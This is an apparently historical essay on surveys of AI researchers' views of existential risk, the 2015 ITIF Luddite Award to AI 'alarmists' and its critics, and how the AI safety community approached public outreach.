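Surveying many researchers is a better way to find out how opinion is distributed than collecting names. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, the philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled four groups in 2012 and 2013 and got 170 replies. They asked when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median respondent gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

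They also asked how good or bad the result would be for humanity. People most often quoted the replies from the 100 most-cited living AI scientists, only 29 of whom answered. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, which Muehlhauser wrote for the World Economic Forum in December 2014, reports that on average these scientists gave a 40% chance to an "on balance good" outcome, the most likely one, and 8% to "existential catastrophe". Sceptics could fairly cite these replies as evidence that the experts expected things to go well, while worried readers could fairly point to the roughly one-in-twelve chance of an existential catastrophe.

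Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, was unconvinced, and in 2016 he did his own one-question survey. He asked the AAAI's 193 fellows, a group of distinguished researchers, when they thought we would achieve superintelligence, and 80 replied. He published the results in MIT Technology Review under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

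Etzioni had asked about a date, not about a threat to humanity, and he treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in MIT Technology Review that people can worry about something more than 25 years away, as they do with climate change. The table shows how much the 25-year cutoff matters.

| When will we achieve superintelligence? | Share of fellows | On Etzioni's reading | On Dafoe and Russell's reading |
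|---|---|---|---|
| Within 25 years | 7.5% | Might see a threat | Might see a threat |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | Sees no threat | Might see a threat |
| Never | 25% | Sees no threat | Sees no threat from superintelligence |

Etzioni could therefore count 92.5% of the fellows as unworried, while Dafoe and Russell could count only 25%. The difference was the 67.5% who had answered "more than 25 years". Russell was one of them, so he was counted among the experts who supposedly saw no threat. Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, would have been counted there too, because he thought the dates in his own poll were probably too early. A survey that classes him as unworried about superintelligence doesn't measure worry. Dafoe and Russell suggested that Etzioni could just as easily have used the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable".

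They were less careful about the earlier poll. They reported that more than half of the top-cited scientists saw at least a 15% chance of a bad outcome, but didn't mention how few had replied. The 15% also covers both existential catastrophe and outcomes that are bad on balance.

In a response on 2 November, Etzioni agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work and apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He still thought that people should judge statements about the risk by data, and that he had supplied some.

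### Larger surveys since then

Katja Grace went on to lead a much larger series of surveys at AI Impacts. In October 2023, she, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). They asked some of the researchers directly for the probability that future AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who got that wording, the median answer was 5% and the average was 16.2% (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The average is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

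Most of these researchers (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that experts were unworried or that most of them expected doom.

Grace's team invited roughly 20,000 researchers, including Dietterich, who read the questions and declined. He told Scientific American that many of them were written from the point of view of an "AI-doomer". A more specific worry is that people who fear AI were more willing to reply. Grace answered this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods. The invitation didn't mention risk, and people who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

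That answers the charge of bias well, but if people who have hardly thought about the subject give the same number as everyone else, the number may not reflect much expertise. The survey's dates are also unreliable. Respondents gave machines an even chance of beating humans at every task by 2047, and of being able to do every job by 2116, though these are nearly the same thing. Grace and colleagues acknowledged that their respondents were experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Muehlhauser had made the same point in 2014 about the earlier poll.

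The largest survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), asked 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for forecasts. O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the written answers into categories. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, and existential risk got 3.4%. Another 4.0% named the problem of keeping AI under control and in line with human values. Of all the respondents, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced its risks.

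Karanam, one of the team, then wrote an article about the survey, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, with the answer "Our survey suggests not" in its headline. This repeats Etzioni's mistake with a different question. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction might still name misinformation as the biggest worry, because it is already happening. Only 4.5% named bias and 7.1% named jobs, but that doesn't show that AI researchers are unconcerned about those. O'Donovan and colleagues do show that extinction was not what most researchers worried about *most*, which is worth knowing after years of headlines about it. One weakness of their sample is that only about 4% of the people they invited are in the results. The response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey.

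Researchers may also disagree because some don't know the argument. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78% of the AI experts in another survey agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the central step in Bostrom's case, so most could not have been rejecting that argument. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas, perhaps because learning the argument makes people worry, or because worried people go and read about it.

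Opinion seems to have moved further since 2024. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Some may have had cyberattacks or lost jobs in mind, so the figure can't be read as a forecast of extinction. But in 2015 the scientists who signed FLI's open letter had asked only for more research, and even Musk had suggested only some regulatory oversight.

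## The 2015 Luddite Award

Robert Atkinson wasn't an AI expert either. He had a doctorate in city and regional planning, and in 2006 he founded ITIF, a Washington think tank that promotes policies to speed up innovation and raise productivity. He ran it for 20 years, according to his profile on ITIF's website. He objected that Musk and Hawking were frightening the public about AI, which he thought would cost the field money and delay its benefits. He did not complain about their lack of credentials. ITIF nominated them for its Luddite Award at the end of 2015.

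### Ten nominees and an online poll

ITIF (2015) announced ten nominees on 21 December and asked the public to pick the worst. The first was "alarmists" who touted an AI apocalypse, "even including respected luminaries such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking". The second was campaigners for a ban on "killer robots", and ITIF named Hawking again here, along with the linguist Noam Chomsky.

The other eight had little to do with either. Vermont and other states had limited automatic licence-plate readers, Ohio and others had banned red-light cameras, California's governor had vetoed radio chips in driving licences, and Wyoming had "effectively" outlawed citizen science. Governments in Europe, China and elsewhere had favoured taxi drivers over the passengers of car-sharing services. The paper industry opposed electronic labels, the Center for Food Safety fought genetically modified food, and, in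 ITIF's view, the Federal Communications Commission had held back broadband.

ITIF announced on 19 January 2016 that the alarmists had come first with 27% of the vote. This was well above the 10% each nominee would have received in an even split, though nearly three-quarters of the voters picked another nominee. The announcement does not give the number of voters. Because they chose to take part, they may not represent the public.

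Reporters got much of this wrong. ITIF gave the award to "a loose coalition of scientists and luminaries", but City AM's headline, *Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk win 2015 Luddite Award*, named only two men. Atkinson had said explicitly that neither was a Luddite. "They are pioneers of science and technology," he said, but he added that they had given "aid and comfort" to a neo-Luddite impulse. It is odd to say that the winners of a Luddite Award are not Luddites, but it fits his argument, which was about the effect of their words.

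The other common mistake was to confuse the winners with the campaigners against killer robots. The weapons letter of July 2015 was about armed machines that do what their owners want, but Bolton (2016), in *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, described it as a warning that a superintelligence might turn on its creators, and treated the award as a reply to it. ITIF had added to the confusion by putting Hawking in both entries. Some errors were stranger. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Innovation Group Nominates Elon Musk for ‘2015 Luddite of The Year Award’*, ITIF objected to Musk's pledging $1 billion to stop the spread of autonomous robots. The money was for OpenAI, a new non-profit company that intended to build AI.

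ITIF had given the award only once before. In January 2015, it announced the nominees for 2014, who included the National Rifle Association, for opposing "smart guns", and journalists who claimed that robots were killing jobs (ITIF, 2015). The Kurzweil Library's *AI ‘alarmists’ nominated for 2015 ‘Luddite Award’* (2015) reported that Arizona, Michigan, New Jersey and Texas won because they had stopped Musk's company, Tesla, from opening shops to sell cars directly to the public. Musk himself was among the targets of the 2015 award.

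### Luddites and neo-Luddites

The original Luddites were English textile workers of the early nineteenth century who smashed machines that threatened to put them out of work. They named themselves after a labourer, Ned Ludd. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812.

Fortune (2023) described the Luddites as skilled users of the textile technologies of their day, whose quarrel was with the industrialists who were taking away their way of life. They did not object to technology as such. *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, a critique published in ACM Ubiquity in February 2016, repeated the economist Paul Krugman's point that petitioners of the time had asked a sensible question: how were men "thrown out of employ" to feed their families? Mechanisation eventually raised British living standards, but it is far from clear that ordinary workers gained anything in the early stages.

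ITIF used the word much more loosely. *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'* (Price, 2015) gives ITIF's definition of a Luddite as "someone who seeks to hold back the introduction of new technologies". ITIF (2015) explained that modern Luddites use "bad ideas" instead of sledgehammers, persuading officials and the public that innovation causes their problems. Atkinson had been attacking "neo-Luddites" since at least March 2014, when *Tech Fear-Mongering Must Stop* (Atkinson, 2014) called them a threat to the economy and society. Hawking and his co-writers published their first warning a month later, so the AI alarmists were a late addition to the groups he opposed.

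Neither meaning of "Luddite" fits the people who warned of AI risk well. The historical Luddites feared for their livelihoods. Andrew Ng, who dismissed the warnings with a joke about overpopulation on Mars but worried about displaced workers, was closer to them than Hawking was. ITIF's own definition requires an attempt to hold a technology back, whereas the signatories of the January 2015 letter had asked for more research. The campaigners against autonomous weapons, the second nominee, did want to keep a technology out of use, so they had a better claim to the award than the first nominee.

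### Atkinson's argument

Without the insult, ITIF's case against the warnings has four premises:

1. Machines that could escape human control are so far off that worrying about them now gains little safety.
2. Talk of doom frightens the public and politicians.
3. Frightened people put less money into AI research and are slower to adopt AI.
4. The income, jobs and other benefits lost in this way are worth more than any safety gained.

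Atkinson concluded that people should stop issuing such warnings. Most AI researchers who dismissed the warnings had argued that they were false, but three of Atkinson's four premises are about the effects the warnings would have. Warnings can frighten politicians just as easily when they are true.

The first premise therefore matters most. In the nominee report, Atkinson conceded that it was debatable whether machines would ever become fully autonomous, but said it "should not be debatable" that this was a long way off, "more like a century than a decade". But panellists at ITIF's own event that summer had disagreed about the timing. According to ITIF, their estimates ranged from 5 years to 150.

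To support the second and third premises, he asked what legislator would want to be known as "the godfather of the technology that destroyed the human race," according to The Kurzweil Library. This is a reasonable guess about politicians, but he named none who had voted against AI research for this reason.

His description of the warnings was also inaccurate. He wrote that in Bostrom's view superintelligent machines "will seek to enslave or exterminate us", but Bostrom had argued that they might destroy humanity as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. He also wrote that people who thought IBM's Watson or a Nest thermostat would be smart enough to take over the world misunderstood AI. He was right about that, but neither Bostrom nor Hawking had made any such claim about Watson or thermostats.

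### The debate in June

ITIF held its event in Washington on 30 June 2015. In the invitation, *Are Super Intelligent Computers Really A Threat to Humanity?*, ITIF asked whether the sky was really falling. Atkinson sat on the panel with Stuart Russell; Nate Soares, who by then ran MIRI; and two robotics researchers, Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon and Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech.

Russell said AI researchers were driving humanity towards a cliff and hoping to run out of petrol before they got there, as reported in CIO's *Will A.I. drive the human race off a cliff* (2015). Veloso suggested that progress would be slow, saying that a robot that played excellent football in 2050 would still be unable to scramble eggs. Atkinson expected "incredibly intelligent machines but not intentionality" for a very long time.

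They agreed about more than these remarks suggest. In ITIF's own summary, *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (McQuinn, 2015), Atkinson agrees that work should be happening now to build safety precautions into future AI. InsideSources reported that he supported funding for this work. According to CIO, he also accepted that if the risk was too high, people should give up the benefit, however important.

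| Question | Atkinson | Russell and Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Should AI research continue? | Yes, two or three times as much of it | Yes, but Russell wanted people to be able to halt it in time |
| Should safety work happen now? | Yes | Yes, and Russell said there was "not nearly enough" |
| How far off is the danger? | A very long way | Breakthroughs could come at any time (Russell) |
| Should people talk publicly about extinction? | No, it could dry up funds or cause a backlash | Even a 5% chance would be "a huge frickin' deal" (Soares) |

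The dispute that the award made so much of is in the last two rows. Atkinson scolded the other panellists for statements that "suggest to policymakers and suggest to the media that we could all die". Soares granted him part of the point, complaining that it was hard to appear in a news article "without two pictures of the Terminator". (McQuinn ended ITIF's summary with a joke about Sarah Connor, the heroine of those films.)

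Atkinson's position was awkward because he wanted somebody to pay for safety precautions but did not want funders to hear about the worst outcome the precautions were meant to prevent. Such a request was possible, since the FLI letter of January 2015 had asked for research without mentioning extinction. But newspapers still wrote about the apocalypse despite the letter's mild wording, and the wording did not satisfy ITIF either, if Gizmodo was right that the nomination was partly aimed at the letter.

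### Russell and Tegmark's reply

Russell and Max Tegmark replied to ITIF on Christmas Eve in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (2015). They read ITIF's report as making three claims and rejected each.

They objected to the name "Luddite" by pointing out that thousands of AI researchers had signed the two open letters, and that Musk had landed a rocket only days before. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, the founder of control theory, had also thought that superhuman machines could be a problem for humanity. If all these people were Luddites, they wrote, "then the word has lost its meaning". The list of names does not settle much, because Atkinson soon agreed that Musk and Hawking were not Luddites, and an inventor can still say something that harms invention. Their better argument was that the aim was to let AI research continue by making sure it stayed beneficial, not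 to slow it down.

Atkinson's second claim was that robots could replace soldiers on the battlefield and might even spare civilians, if programmers could make them attack only known combatants. Russell and Tegmark compared the researchers who wanted a ban on autonomous weapons to the biologists and chemists who had supported bans on biological and chemical weapons. Those bans had not stopped either science from flourishing, and President Nixon had emphasised that giving up biological weapons would not harm American security. The comparison responds well to the fear that a ban would damage AI research, but it doesn't address Atkinson's point about casualties, which had no real parallel in the case of anthrax.

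Third, they took ITIF to be saying that long-term safety research was unnecessary and might reduce funding. They gave the usual reply that the work might take decades and so should start early. They added that without it, smaller failures of control, like the stock market's "Flash Crash", might reduce public confidence in AI and slow research down.

They were a little unfair to Atkinson. He had supported safety research at a debate with Russell six months earlier, and his main target was frightening talk. But his report did call worry "premature" and mentioned money for controlling AI only as the funding that would remain once the rest was gone. A reader who had missed the debate would hardly have guessed that he wanted such work done.

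### Did the money dry up?

Atkinson's third premise was that continuing the "negative campaign" against AI could "dry up funding for AI research", except for research on controlling it.

The evidence was already against the claim when he made it. Russell and Tegmark noted that AI had attracted more investment than ever during the two years of warnings. Musk had given $10 million for safety research and the Leverhulme Trust had followed with $15 million, but OpenAI's founders, including Musk, the best-known alarmist, had just committed $1 billion, 40 times those two sums combined. The Kurzweil Library noticed that ITIF had left OpenAI out of its statement on the nominees. By January, Atkinson was calling it an "obvious irony" that hardly anyone invested as much in advancing AI as Musk.

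The prediction fared worse over the following decade. In February 2026 Atkinson was asking whether AI was in a boom or a bubble, which is a question about too much investment rather than too little. He expected "a few hiccups" followed by strong growth, according to ITIF (2026). In October, the summary of another of his articles on ITIF's website began, "AI investment is booming".

Atkinson had warned that funding might dry up, and nothing like that happened. Investment might have grown even faster if Hawking had kept quiet, though no one can test this, and Atkinson's warning was not about slightly slower growth. Private investment also doesn't test the "godfather" remark, which was about legislators.

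Atkinson also warned at the June debate of a backlash that would halt progress, and this warning has proved more accurate. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill called the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. That month Daniel Castro, who had introduced the 2015 debate and later succeeded Atkinson as president of ITIF, wrote in *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026), published by ITIF's Center for Data Innovation, that fears about advanced AI were producing calls for a slowdown, a pause or permanent bans. So doom talk can move politicians, which was the second premise. But it took more than ten years and far more powerful machines, and the bill is not law. Whether such a law would be a loss also depends on how dangerous the machines are, a question Atkinson wanted to treat as closed.

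### Mockery of ITIF

SpaceX landed a rocket upright on the day of ITIF's nominations. Maynard (2015), in *Why a famous technologist is being branded a Luddite*, called the coincidence an "odd juxtaposition, to say the least".

Others were ruder. VentureBeat published the view that by grouping Musk with Ned Ludd, ITIF had only exposed "just how extreme that philosophy has become". Gizmodo's writer thought most of the list made sense, but that ITIF "has gone too far" with the AI alarmists. At Inverse, Blum, in *The People Calling Elon Musk a Luddite Are Trolling the Future*, could find no plausible definition that made Musk a Luddite. Blum's colleague Patel, in *Tech Think Tank Gives Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking Annual 'Luddite Award'*, found the label ridiculous but agreed with ITIF that predictions of an apocalypse fed public fear when nothing like Skynet was close to existing.

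The longer criticisms were about manners as much as AI. In WBUR's *Blinded By The Shiny New Thing* (2016), the essayist Julie Wittes Schlack admitted to knowing almost nothing about AI, but objected to political belligerence spreading into science. ACM Ubiquity's critic compared the prize to the Golden Fleece Awards, with which Senator William Proxmire ridiculed wasteful public spending from 1975 to 1988. Proxmire often targeted government-funded research, and people accused him of making scientists afraid to take risks. ITIF, which promotes innovation, was therefore using a method known for discouraging it. The critic shared ITIF's impatience with baseless fears, such as those about vaccines, but thought the honest response was to point out the errors. The critic also speculated that ITIF may have been trying to please the technology companies that provided most of its funding.

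Few of these writers defended Bostrom's argument. They mostly defended Musk, by listing his rockets and cars. Those show that he liked technology, but they aren't evidence about whether AI is dangerous. ACM Ubiquity's critic thought that the award had attracted little attention, and that this was the best thing about it.

### ITIF since the award

ITIF kept criticizing AI alarmism but changed its argument. It published a report on AI myths whose title began "It's Going To Kill Us!", and it was still complaining of alarmism in 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton and others signed the statement on extinction. In ITIF's *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism* (2023), David Moschella said he at first assumed that so many experts "must be seeing something that I don't". He listened to their interviews, heard only familiar fears, and concluded that machines would not surpass human intelligence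 in general "for a very long time, if ever".

Six months later ITIF took a rather different position before the US Senate. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Omaar (2023) made fun of "God-like AI" and recalled the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. But Omaar also observed that experts disagreed about AI and that politicians could not tell which of them were right, so they would have to "contend with the potential risks". Omaar proposed an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial life, to develop tests for human-level general AI, watch for its arrival and plan whom to alert.

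By September 2026, ITIF no longer argued that superintelligence was a century away. Castro wrote that the present limits of AI "do not mean that superintelligence is impossible or distant". He called for serious spending on testing, monitoring and containment, and objected mainly to numerical estimates of the risk, such as an Anthropic researcher's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade. He argued that nobody could calculate such a figure because there was no record of past cases. That is true, but extinction could never leave such a record in time to be useful, and the lack of one also makes it hard to show that the risk is small.

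ITIF (2026) opposed the Sanders and Casar bill, arguing that the worst risks "remain speculative". It also argued that China would not stop, a point that had no part in the 2015 award. Atkinson, now a senior fellow, was writing about "techno-doom panics". In *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, Pethokoukis (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank, made a similar charge against people who wanted superintelligence banned.

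The accusation of Luddism had changed less than the group of people it could apply to. In 2015 Russell and Tegmark could say that nobody in their movement wanted to slow AI down. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all supported slowing the development of the most advanced systems, and Castro noted that Musk did too. All four would qualify as Luddites under the definition ITIF used in 2015.

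## What safety researchers said and did about publicity afterwards

Atkinson wanted people to stop telling the public that AI might kill everyone. By 2017 many members of the safety community also opposed public outreach, meaning deliberate efforts to bring AI risk to a mass audience rather than to researchers, officials or donors. Unlike Atkinson, they thought the danger might be close enough to justify full-time work.

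There is weaker evidence than one might expect that safety researchers began to fear, or feared more, after 2014 that publicity would damage their credibility, or that they gave this fear as a reason for keeping quiet. They had recently watched newspapers illustrate a philosopher's argument with red-eyed robots while eminent researchers laughed at it. They might have learned from this that clumsy publicity can lose a cause the respect of serious people even when its arguments are good.

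### Fear of looking like cranks before 2014

The fear of bad publicity was at least four years older than the headlines. In August 2010 a graduate student in pure mathematics posted *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010) on Less Wrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky had founded. The student argued that speakers who don't seem credible make their audience less willing to think about existential risk at all, because listeners who hear one outlandish claim come to dislike everything the speaker stands for. Other people, who may never have heard the speaker, then avoid the subject so that they aren't associated with it. The student concluded that such speakers increase existential risk, even if their claims are true.

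The main example was Yudkowsky himself, who had said that if a meteorite hit him, a colleague would take over "responsibility for seeing the planet through to safety". The student knew many clever people who had heard of Yudkowsky and did not find his claims credible. The student concluded that donations to the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, probably did more harm than good, and advised donors to withhold their money until the staff took more care. One commenter agreed and thought an outsider who read about a recent quarrel on the site would reasonably suspect "some loony cult thing". In February 2014, two months before Hawking and his co-writers published their first warning, the student added a note that the criticisms no longer applied to MIRI.

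This clearly describes a loss of credibility, but journalists played no part in it, and the student blamed the manner of the people giving the warnings. Others on the site expected trouble from the press. In a discussion from those years, one participant thought the media would go too far as soon as credible people called AI a threat, because they always did. Another remarked that *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* had already had a chance to influence public opinion.

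AI researchers also worried about their reputations. Holden Karnofsky, who led the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016) that in the years after 2007, all sorts of people had told him MIRI's views were "wacky" or "silly". After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he got to know more people who worked on AI. He began to sense that their colleagues had no concrete reasons to dismiss the risks, but were mostly either uninterested in them or reluctant to discuss them "for fear of appearing unserious". Stories about Musk's demon can't have caused this reluctance, because Musk had not yet mentioned the demon.

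### A closed conference and a careful letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015, ten weeks after Musk's remark and a month after Hawking's BBC interview. FLI admitted no journalists and applied what it called Chatham House rules, under which nobody could share a participant's talk or statements without permission. The usual rule is looser and lets people repeat what they heard if they don't reveal who said it. According to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the aim was "candid and constructive discussions".

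FLI did not mention how the press had treated Musk and Hawking. Given the timing, the organisers may well have had it in mind, but they may have closed the meeting to the press for more ordinary reasons. The guests included Google's general counsel and the founders of DeepMind and Vicarious, who might not have speculated about the dangers of their own products in front of a reporter.

The programme was as measured as the letter that followed, which more or less had to be mild to suit everyone in the room. Only one of the five main sessions dealt with an intelligence explosion, and its title was a question, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Bostrom, Musk and Tallinn spoke at that session, as did Bart Selman, who would soon tell Popular Science that he was not very worried about AI taking over. Three other sessions covered the economy, the law and how people might build human-level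 AI, and another gave an overview of all these subjects.

In August 2015 the staff of GiveWell, the charity evaluator Karnofsky had co-founded, published a long review titled *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*. Because the letter was so mild, they could not tell whether the people who signed it thought that losing control of AI was a problem worth researching. They reasoned that if some prominent AI researchers had signed without meaning this, those researchers had not thought much about the question, which was itself a reason to worry.

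Karnofsky also thought the letter too broad to count as a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments. Reports of what people had said at the conference persuaded him more. He had suspected that AI researchers had strong objections to MIRI's ideas but weren't bothering to publish them, and after the conference he no longer believed this. Closed meetings had helped persuade at least one important donor, which may have been a reason to hold more of them, although Karnofsky did not say so.

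FLI still made some of its work public, though. It published the letter six days after the conference ended, and later posted files from 13 of the 17 speakers' presentations. According to GiveWell, FLI's request for grant proposals that year suggested short courses on AI for journalists, officials and philanthropists. The offer to pay for such courses implies that FLI had not given up on the press, but thought journalists needed to learn more about AI.

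### What funders and advisers wrote from 2015 to 2017

GiveWell's staff opposed lobbying for regulation, which they thought would be premature because people understood the risks and policy options so poorly. They did not give press coverage as a reason. They also did not think the subject was too dangerous to study. They argued that governments might regulate AI anyway, and would do it better if somebody had thought carefully about it first.

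The clearest link between press coverage and restraint is in Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, from May 2016, which announced that Open Philanthropy would make AI risk a major priority and warned that it would be easy to do harm while trying to do good. Karnofsky believed that attempts to publicize the risks had already contributed to inaccurate media portrayals. Such portrayals could lead to premature regulation, and AI researchers who opposed the regulation might then turn against any discussion of the risks. In his list of reservations, he wrote that he did not want to make this "unfortunate pattern" worse.

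Karnofsky didn't name Musk, Hawking or any article when he complained about the media in May 2016, but given the timing, he was almost certainly referring to the coverage that began in 2014.

It is less clear that he feared looking like a crank. The researchers in his account become hostile because they dislike regulation, not because they find the warnings silly. His worry was quite close to Atkinson's, since he thought regulating AI then might slow down systems that posed few risks and did a lot of good. He did fear that people might take research on the risks less seriously, but he connected this with a different mistake, encouraging particular lines of research without enough advice from leading AI researchers.

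The reception of *Superintelligence* did more than anything else to change Karnofsky's mind about AI risk. He had skimmed the book before it came out and would have expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. Instead, public figures praised it, Russell agreed with part of it, and Karnofsky did not find the critics' objections compelling. The publicity gave him reason to fund the cause, but also to be careful about how he discussed it. He and his colleagues worked out a communications strategy and asked 35 people, mostly AI researchers, for confidential conversations. He was also wary of paying people to talk about the misuse of AI, because the money would give them an incentive to attract as much attention as possible.

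80,000 Hours, a charity that helps people choose careers that do a lot of good, came closest to warning that publicity could damage the issue's credibility. In its 2017 guide to AI risk, Wiblin warned that sensationalist advocacy, or advocacy by people without the necessary technical understanding, could "make the issue appear less credible". He added that much of the media coverage misrepresented experts' concerns, and told readers to inform themselves thoroughly and be sober and accurate.

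Wiblin still wanted publicity, but of a better kind, and he included publicising the cause in his short list of ways to help. The guide opened with a stirring quotation from the science editor of the *Financial Times*, and Wiblin named Hawking before Russell when he gave examples of worried experts.

That June, Wiblin (2017), in *Miles Brundage on the world’s desperate need for AI strategists*, asked Brundage how seriously he took the fear that people without enough expertise might bring the field into disrepute. Brundage, who had reviewed Bostrom's book in 2015 and now worked at FHI, agreed that people could discredit themselves or their cause by being "too alarmist". But he pointed out that doing nothing had risks too, and said, "Whatever you do in the near term, there will be Terminator pictures". If the pictures will appear anyway, they aren't much of a reason to keep quiet. He also praised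 the Puerto Rico conference and the open letter for drawing a lot of attention to the issue.

Soares of MIRI also kept talking openly about extinction despite the pictures. He did so at ITIF's debate in June 2015, where he complained about them.

### The case against outreach in 2017

Not everyone in the field was as relaxed about publicity as Brundage. In August 2017 Zach Freitas-Groff, in *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that proposing public outreach went "significantly against the grain" of most people working on AI safety. The predominant view, he reported, was that only research was useful for the time being and that even outreach to elites should wait. He had asked a week earlier whether this was right, and listed the answers that had moved him towards seeing why outreach might be a bad idea:

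1. Nobody knew yet how to make advanced AI safe, so nobody knew what policies to ask for.
2. Regulation could tie the hands of ethical developers and leave the field to bad ones, much as other industries move to countries with looser rules.
3. Nearly all the danger lay in the future. Working on AI safety in 2017 was like working on climate change in 1900.
4. It was unclear how harmful autonomous weapons would be, so even a campaign against those might be a mistake.

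This list includes neither Terminator pictures nor the mockery of AI researchers, but Freitas-Groff went on to reject the idea that winning over members of the public would be counterproductive. He accepted that they might explain the problem badly, but thought that only confrontational outreach was bound to polarise people. Presumably somebody had raised this worry with him, and it is the closest his post comes to a fear about the movement's image.

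Freitas-Groff was giving his impression rather than a count, and the field was probably more divided than he suggested. Two months earlier, 80,000 Hours was promoting Brundage's new guide to careers in AI policy, and Brundage was recommending jobs in Congress and the civil service. This is hard to reconcile with a general belief that outreach to elites should wait.

### What people remembered later

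After ChatGPT made AI a major public issue, a longtime reader of Less Wrong asked in *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023) why nobody had spent the previous 10 or 15 years preparing to convince the public, with media training, slogans and political allies.

Several people answered that there had been too few of them. One had been at FHI in about 2019, when its researchers noticed growing hostility between people working on AI safety and people working on AI ethics. They expected the quarrel to get worse once AI became big news and had ideas for making peace, but nobody had time to carry them out. A project to test ways of talking to the public about existential risk came to nothing for the same reason. This is believable, because Wiblin had estimated in 2017 that fewer than 100 people worldwide worked directly on making AI safe.

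Others recalled that in the early days people had expected some brilliant programmer to suddenly build a superintelligence in a basement. If it happened that way, there would have been little point in persuading voters or officials. Another answer was that nobody had known what to ask governments for, so any plan would have gone out of date every couple of years.

One person wrote that people at MIRI and on Less Wrong had "actively resisted" a marketing push aimed at mass persuasion, perhaps because they feared it would damage their own thinking. Another said that the community's thinkers had so little faith in public debate that they sometimes discouraged people from trying broad outreach. A third thought they had been right to hold back, because Less Wrong regulars tend to get excited about exotic theories of decision-making and consciousness, which would have weakened the simple case for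 worrying about AI. The mathematics student had described this kind of loss of credibility in 2010, caused by the advocates rather than the newspapers.

None of these people blamed the coverage of 2014 and 2015. A few rejected the question and pointed out that others had been explaining AI risk to the public for years, on a YouTube channel from 2017 and at the news site Vox from 2018. One vaguely recalled that people worried about AI had started moving to Washington around 2015. If that is right, some of them turned to officials soon after the episode.

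*Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 safety experts, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. Three of them said that the field had underestimated the value of winning over the public and passing laws. Jamie Bernardi attributed this to a general mistrust of governments and too little faith in people's ability to coordinate. Holly Elmore, who founded the American branch of the campaign group PauseAI, suspected that researchers wanted the solution to be technical because they enjoyed technical work. Many interviewees criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available for an interview.

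One of the 17, the AI researcher David Krueger, thought the community was too scared of sensationalist phrases such as "AI might take over", which he considered good for getting attention. The community seems to have learned to fear ridicule, but it could have learned this from academic colleagues as easily as from the press. Krueger also said, in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, that until quite recently most academics had written the field off as "very fringe".

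*The AI safety movement needs normies*, an April 2026 article in the AI publication Transformer, explained the field's silence by saying that the safety community had kept the public out "by design". According to the article, members believed that a small group of very clever people could solve the problem, and they worried that public or political attention might start a race to build superintelligence. The article argued that events had shown this worry to be reasonable, because *Superintelligence* became a bestseller and then helped motivate the founding of OpenAI.

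This explanation mentions an event of 2014. On this account, publicity was dangerous because rich and capable people took the warnings seriously and responded by building AI themselves. That is nearly the opposite of the lesson about looking crankish, since nobody would have founded a company because of warnings that merely seemed ridiculous.

### How much the coverage explains

The table sets out what each source gave as a reason for caution, and whether it referred to the episode.

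| Source | Does it refer to the coverage of 2014 and 2015? | Reasons for caution |
|---|---|---|
| *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, August 2010 | No, it came earlier | Credibility |
| Future of Life Institute, on its January 2015 conference | No | Candid discussion |
| GiveWell, August 2015 | No | Bad regulation |
| Karnofsky, May 2016 | Almost certainly, though not by name | Bad regulation, hostile AI researchers |
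| Brundage, interviewed by Wiblin, June 2017 | Only to Terminator pictures in general | Credibility, with reservations |
| Wiblin's guide, 2017 | Only to media coverage in general | Credibility, fear of an arms race |
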